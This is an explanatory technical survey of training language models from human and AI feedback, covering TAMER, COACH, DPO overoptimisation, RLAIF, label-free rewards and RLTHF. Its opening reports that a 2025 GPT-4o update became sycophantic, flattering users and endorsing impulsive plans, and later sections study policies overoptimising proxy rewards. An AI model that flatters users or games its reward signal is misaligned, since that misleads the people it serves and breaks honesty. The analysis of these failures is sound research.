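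On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model praised users excessively and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. That May, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

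The thumbs data avoided the usual cost and delay of human feedback, and they were plentiful and came from the product's own users. However, the update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI thought that several changes that looked good separately might have caused the sycophancy together. Without a version of the update that left out only the thumbs signal, nobody can say how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

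Like the reward, the evaluations OpenAI used to approve the release did not measure sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a small test seemed to like it. A few expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive.

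## Trials of training without a reward model or without human labels

A reward model is one way to cope with slow and expensive human judgement. People can also reward a policy while it acts, developers can train the policy on comparison labels without a separate reward model, or an AI model can judge in place of people. Only some of these methods make labels cheaper or faster to collect, and most still train the policy against a proxy.

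### Rewarding an agent while it acts

Before researchers applied RLHF to language models, they trained simple agents by having a person watch and signal approval or disapproval. The best-known method is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that the trainer has to recognise good behaviour but need not be able to perform the task.

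Feedback of this kind arrives in about a second, but by then the agent has taken several more actions. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the agent cannot tell which action the reward was for. TAMER spreads the credit over recent actions, using a probability distribution for the trainer's reaction time. Suppose the agent acts every 0.2 seconds and the trainer takes between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, with every delay in that range equally likely. A reward of +1 then gives 1/3 to each of the three actions in the window. If the trainer sends another +1 after 0.2 seconds, the credits add up, and the four actions receive 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3.

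*Deep TAMER* (2017) describes a version with a deep neural network. This version uses the full +1 as the target for each of the three actions but gives each one a smaller weight in training. It also stores the feedback and learns from it repeatedly, because people give so little of it. Zhang and colleagues report that a Deep TAMER agent became better at its task than the people who trained it.

TAMER gets labels faster but still uses a reward model. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes how the agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback and then chooses actions based on the reward it predicts.

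COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) does remove the reward model. It puts the trainer's feedback straight into the policy-gradient update:

change in parameters ∝ feedback × ∇ log π(action | state)

In COACH, feedback of +1 makes an action more probable, −1 makes it less probable, and 0 leaves its probability unchanged. The feedback replaces the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which introduced COACH, justifies this with experiments in which people's feedback depended on how good the agent already was. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) notes that trainers may praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and penalise it later. Under a reward model with a fixed standard, those two labels would contradict each other.

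COACH accounts for the trainer's reaction time with a single fixed delay. In the original version, the delay was six time steps, or 0.2 seconds. The agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) acted more slowly, and its delay was one step, or just over a second. The delay has to suit the trainer, because if someone took 0.4 seconds to react in the original version, COACH would credit an action six steps after the one they meant.

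The 2017 paper reports that COACH converges to a local optimum when feedback depends on the policy. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can still behave sub-optimally under three plausible kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was meant for. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

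Another direct method, Advise, treats feedback as a statement that an action was right or wrong. If the trainer is correct with probability C and has called an action right Δ more times than wrong, the method estimates the probability that the action is right as

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8 and Δ at 3, this is 98.5%. A few noisy signals can therefore give high confidence, but only if the same situation comes up repeatedly, which is common in a small game and rare in long written answers.

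### Why direct rewards stay small

Direct rewards suit tasks in which the agent acts no faster than a person can watch. Researchers used COACH to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to move in real time anyway. A simulator, however, can run much faster than anyone can watch. COACH also reduces only the delay in getting feedback, since the trainer's hours still cost as much.

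People who give feedback directly often end up training a model to replace them. Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which a person blocks an agent's catastrophic actions during training. The blocked actions can then be used to train a classifier that takes over the blocking.

Translation is a larger task in which people can still judge single outputs quickly. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler compared five-point ratings of single translations with choices between two. Raters were about equally consistent on both, and the ratings were easier for a model to learn from. A reward model trained on ratings of only 800 translations was enough to improve a translation system by more than one point of BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with reference translations, but this method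 still relied on a proxy for human judgment.

Heavy user traffic could in principle make the reward model unnecessary. A product that collected a million ratings a day could fill a batch of 512 every 44 seconds and score two million outputs in two days, without paying labellers. This would reduce both cost and delay, provided the ratings measured the right thing. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues found that five-star ratings from eBay users were too unreliable to produce a significant improvement, although signals from how people used the site's search did help. Thumbs-up data at OpenAI and Meta had the further problem of favouring agreeable answers.

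### How a policy can be its own reward model

The derivation of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparison labels, starts from the formula for the policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

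r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))), where s(y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The score s is called the implicit reward. It depends only on how much training has changed the policy's probability of giving an answer, so fitting s to the labels trains the policy directly. Suppose training has made the Ramaphosa answer three times as probable and the Zuma answer half as probable. With β at 0.5, the scores differ by 0.5 × log 6, or 0.90, so the predicted share of people who prefer the Ramaphosa answer is 71%.

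DPO saves computation by not sampling and scoring new outputs during training, but each human comparison still costs as much and takes as long to collect. Kim and colleagues blame the cost and latency of human feedback for DPO's main drawback, which is that developers usually collect the comparisons before training and never update them.

### Overoptimisation without a separate proxy

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also overoptimises, so the problem does not come only from a policy searching for high scores from a separate network. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation labels, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

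For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak KL constraint, most models performed best after only a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once. The largest overoptimised less, and hardly at all with IPO.

IPO may hold up better than DPO because of its loss function. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards widens, so training keeps widening it. IPO penalises any departure from a fixed gap, so widening the gap past that target raises the loss.

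The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than it is for that particular formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the labels constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and one person prefers A to B while another prefers B to A. If the starting policy gave A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest when they stay equally probable. This is true of a policy that writes each of them half the time, but also of one that almost always writes C, which nobody has judged.

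The loss leaves the same freedom when labels don't conflict. In the South Africa example, it depends only on the sixfold change in the odds between the two answers, so it would be the same if the Ramaphosa answer had fallen to 30% of its original probability and the Zuma answer to 5%, with the remaining probability going to other answers. Rafailov and colleagues saw this in a small artificial environment, where all three methods moved probability from the labelled sequences to unlabelled ones. In the language models, summaries at first improved as the preferred answers became less likely, so falling probabilities were not always harmful.

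A developer would struggle to notice the decline from the training statistics, because among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons had no clear relation to the quality of the summaries. Correcting for excessive length did not prevent overoptimisation. The models were small and the judge was GPT-4, so the results are little guide to where quality would peak for a current model judged by people. They do show that a policy trained without a separate reward model still contains a proxy reward.

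### Fresh comparisons for DPO

Later work has tried to improve DPO by collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers. Kim and colleagues proved that every method that learns from offline labels progresses slowly in the worst case, so a better loss function could not remove the problem. In their experiments on language models, DPO with fresh comparisons beat DPO with fixed data and kept improving from round to round.

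They also tested reward distillation, in which the policy learns how much the rewards of two answers differ instead of only which answer won. In theory the policy learns faster this way if the rewards are exact, because a single choice between two answers is partly random. But the method requires numerical rewards, which brings back a separate reward model or AI judge.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, training without a reward model did worse than training with one, even with fresh labels. Using fresh human labels also means waiting for judges again. Kim and colleagues mention AI feedback as a source of real-time labels, but warn that training repeatedly on one AI judge's signals can lead to overfitting.

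### How an AI judge labels and scores

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model instead of people to supply the labels. Lee and colleagues gave the language model instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and prompted it to explain which was better. They then read off the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the preferred answer. Because the order of the answers can affect the result, they repeated the process with the order reversed and averaged the probabilities. If an answer gets 70% in one order and 50% in the other, its label is 60%. A reward model can be trained directly on that percentage, which contains more information than a simple choice between the two answers.

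In their main comparison, they trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large. People then ranked answers from the policies trained with each reward model, with no ties allowed.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against starting policy | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against starting policy | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
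| Direct AI scores against starting policy | 74% | 66% |

The differences between human and AI feedback were not statistically significant. In a separate harmlessness test, people rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% before either. Both kinds of feedback made answers longer, which may have impressed the raters. But both trained policies still beat the starting policy after a correction for length. Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone.

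The last row of the table comes from a version with no trained reward model. The judge assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 10 for a new answer, and the reward is the probability-weighted average, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the judge gives a 20% chance to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the average is 7.1 and the reward is about 0.36. The judge was much smaller than in the other AI-feedback runs. People preferred the directly scored policy's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model had learned from a judge of the same size.

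Direct scoring avoids one cause of outdated reward models because the judge was not fitted to the starting policy's answers. It reduces both the cost and the delay of feedback, but the judge's score is still a proxy for human judgment.

### Noisy people and biased machines

Advocates of AI feedback emphasise its speed and scale. Li and colleagues at Tencent considered it well suited to periods when a team changes its training strategy often and cannot wait for human feedback. In their 2024 results, however, training on labels from GPT-3.5 had mixed effects. Human judges preferred the model's answers more often in comparisons, but the share of answers they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. The model's style had improved, but some of its answers had become less correct.

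That fall is 11 of the 240 test prompts, so some of it may be chance. The labels explain the fall more clearly. For each main kind of task, the team had people check 500 of the AI's choices. The improved method in the last column used known correct answers.

| Task | Accuracy of plain AI labels | Accuracy with the improved method |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 48% | 82% |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
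| Open questions | 78% | 78% |
| Other tasks | 57% | 57% |

GPT-3.5 judged answers to multiple-choice questions no better than chance. It tended to reward detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were right. In the improved method, the AI checked each final answer against the known solution and ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. It then compared the reasoning behind the correct answers and left the wrong ones tied. This raised the cost per prompt by less than a tenth. With the improved method, which also added training on harmful prompts, satisfaction rose 2.08 points above its starting level, a gain equal to five prompts. Current judges are far better than GPT-3.5 at mathematics, but checking answers this way still requires a known solution.

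Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data as low-noise and high-bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias. Suppose 65% of people prefer a concise answer to a padded one, while an AI judge chooses the padded one 60% of the time. A majority of 100 human labels would favour the concise answer more than 99% of the time. With 100,000 AI labels, the majority would almost certainly favour the padded one. The human labels would cost $100 at $1 each, and the AI labels up to $1,000.

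Lambert's rule is only a rough guide, because whether human or AI bias does more damage depends on the task. Human judges can be biased too. Labellers in the study by Ziegler and colleagues rewarded copied summaries, and persuasive wrong answers misled readers. On harmlessness, Lee and colleagues got better results from AI labels than from human ones.

### Rewards without any preference labels

Some methods use no preference labels. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) trained a policy using a second language model, which they call the verifier. The verifier assigns a probability to each word or word fragment in an answer rather than comparing or grading answers, and more probable text earns a higher reward.

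Models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters trained this way beat their starting versions in comparisons judged by GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gorbett and Shirazi write that the method "matches" DPO, but their policy won only 44% of comparisons with a DPO model trained from the same starting point, a clear loss over 805 test prompts. A verifier with random parameters also produced a policy that beat the starting version 56% of the time, against 59% to 70% for real verifiers, so part of the gain did not depend on what the verifier had learned.

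The method costs little and requires no waiting for people, but its proxy is further from human judgement than an AI judge's opinion. It trains the policy to write more like the verifier, so a correct answer that is improbable under the verifier gets less reward than a more probable mistake. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge this risk but did not test long training runs, where it would be most likely to appear.

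### Sending people only the doubtful labels

If AI labels are good on easy pairs and wrong on certain hard ones, people need to judge only the hard ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a way of finding them:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. A label that contradicts the pattern in the others ends up near the bottom.
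3. They reverse the most contradictory labels without asking anyone, and send people the next ones up.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the AI labels that look reliable. The cycle then starts again.

To save labels, the researchers ran the cycle on a quarter of the data and used the final reward model to relabel all of it. People had to label 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations (about 9,700 instead of 161,000) and 7% of the pairs of Reddit summaries. The reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on conversations and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries. In a separate test that began with labels from GPT-4o mini, repeating the cycle with no human labels left accuracy at about 75%.

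Xu and colleagues then used DPO to train policies on the different sets of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's answers to the starting policy's.

| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
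| All human, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human, corrected | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues considered the original human labels too noisy to serve as the standard, so they fitted a reward model to all of them and reversed every label that conflicted with the model's predictions. This changed 25% of the labels for conversations and 20% for summaries. They used the corrected labels in place of human answers throughout the study, including for the 6–7% that people supposedly supplied.

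The saving is less certain than it looks because nobody collected new labels for the doubtful pairs, and the full set of human labels had already helped remove much of the noise from the simulated answers. Real people would probably disagree most on these pairs, so a developer might need several judgements of each. With three people per pair, the human share would rise from 6% to 18%, which would still be a large saving.

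The table is also relevant to the dispute about noise and bias. Policies trained on GPT-4o's labels did almost as well as those trained on the original human labels. Once a reward model had smoothed out the human labels, they were clearly better than GPT-4o's on conversations. These results are consistent with the human labels being noisy and the AI labels biased, although the judge was another AI model and may have been biased too.

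RLTHF lowers the cost of labelling but makes the wait for each batch of labels matter more. Each round used human labels for 1% of the full dataset, so reaching 6% or 7% took six or seven rounds. If labels arrived weekly, the reward model would take more than a month to finish, whereas a developer who labelled everything at once would wait for one much larger delivery. Spreading the labels over several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points compared with collecting them all at once. Xu and colleagues saw no significant benefit from very small batches, and because each batch adds another wait for people, they recommend dividing the labels into about two batches.
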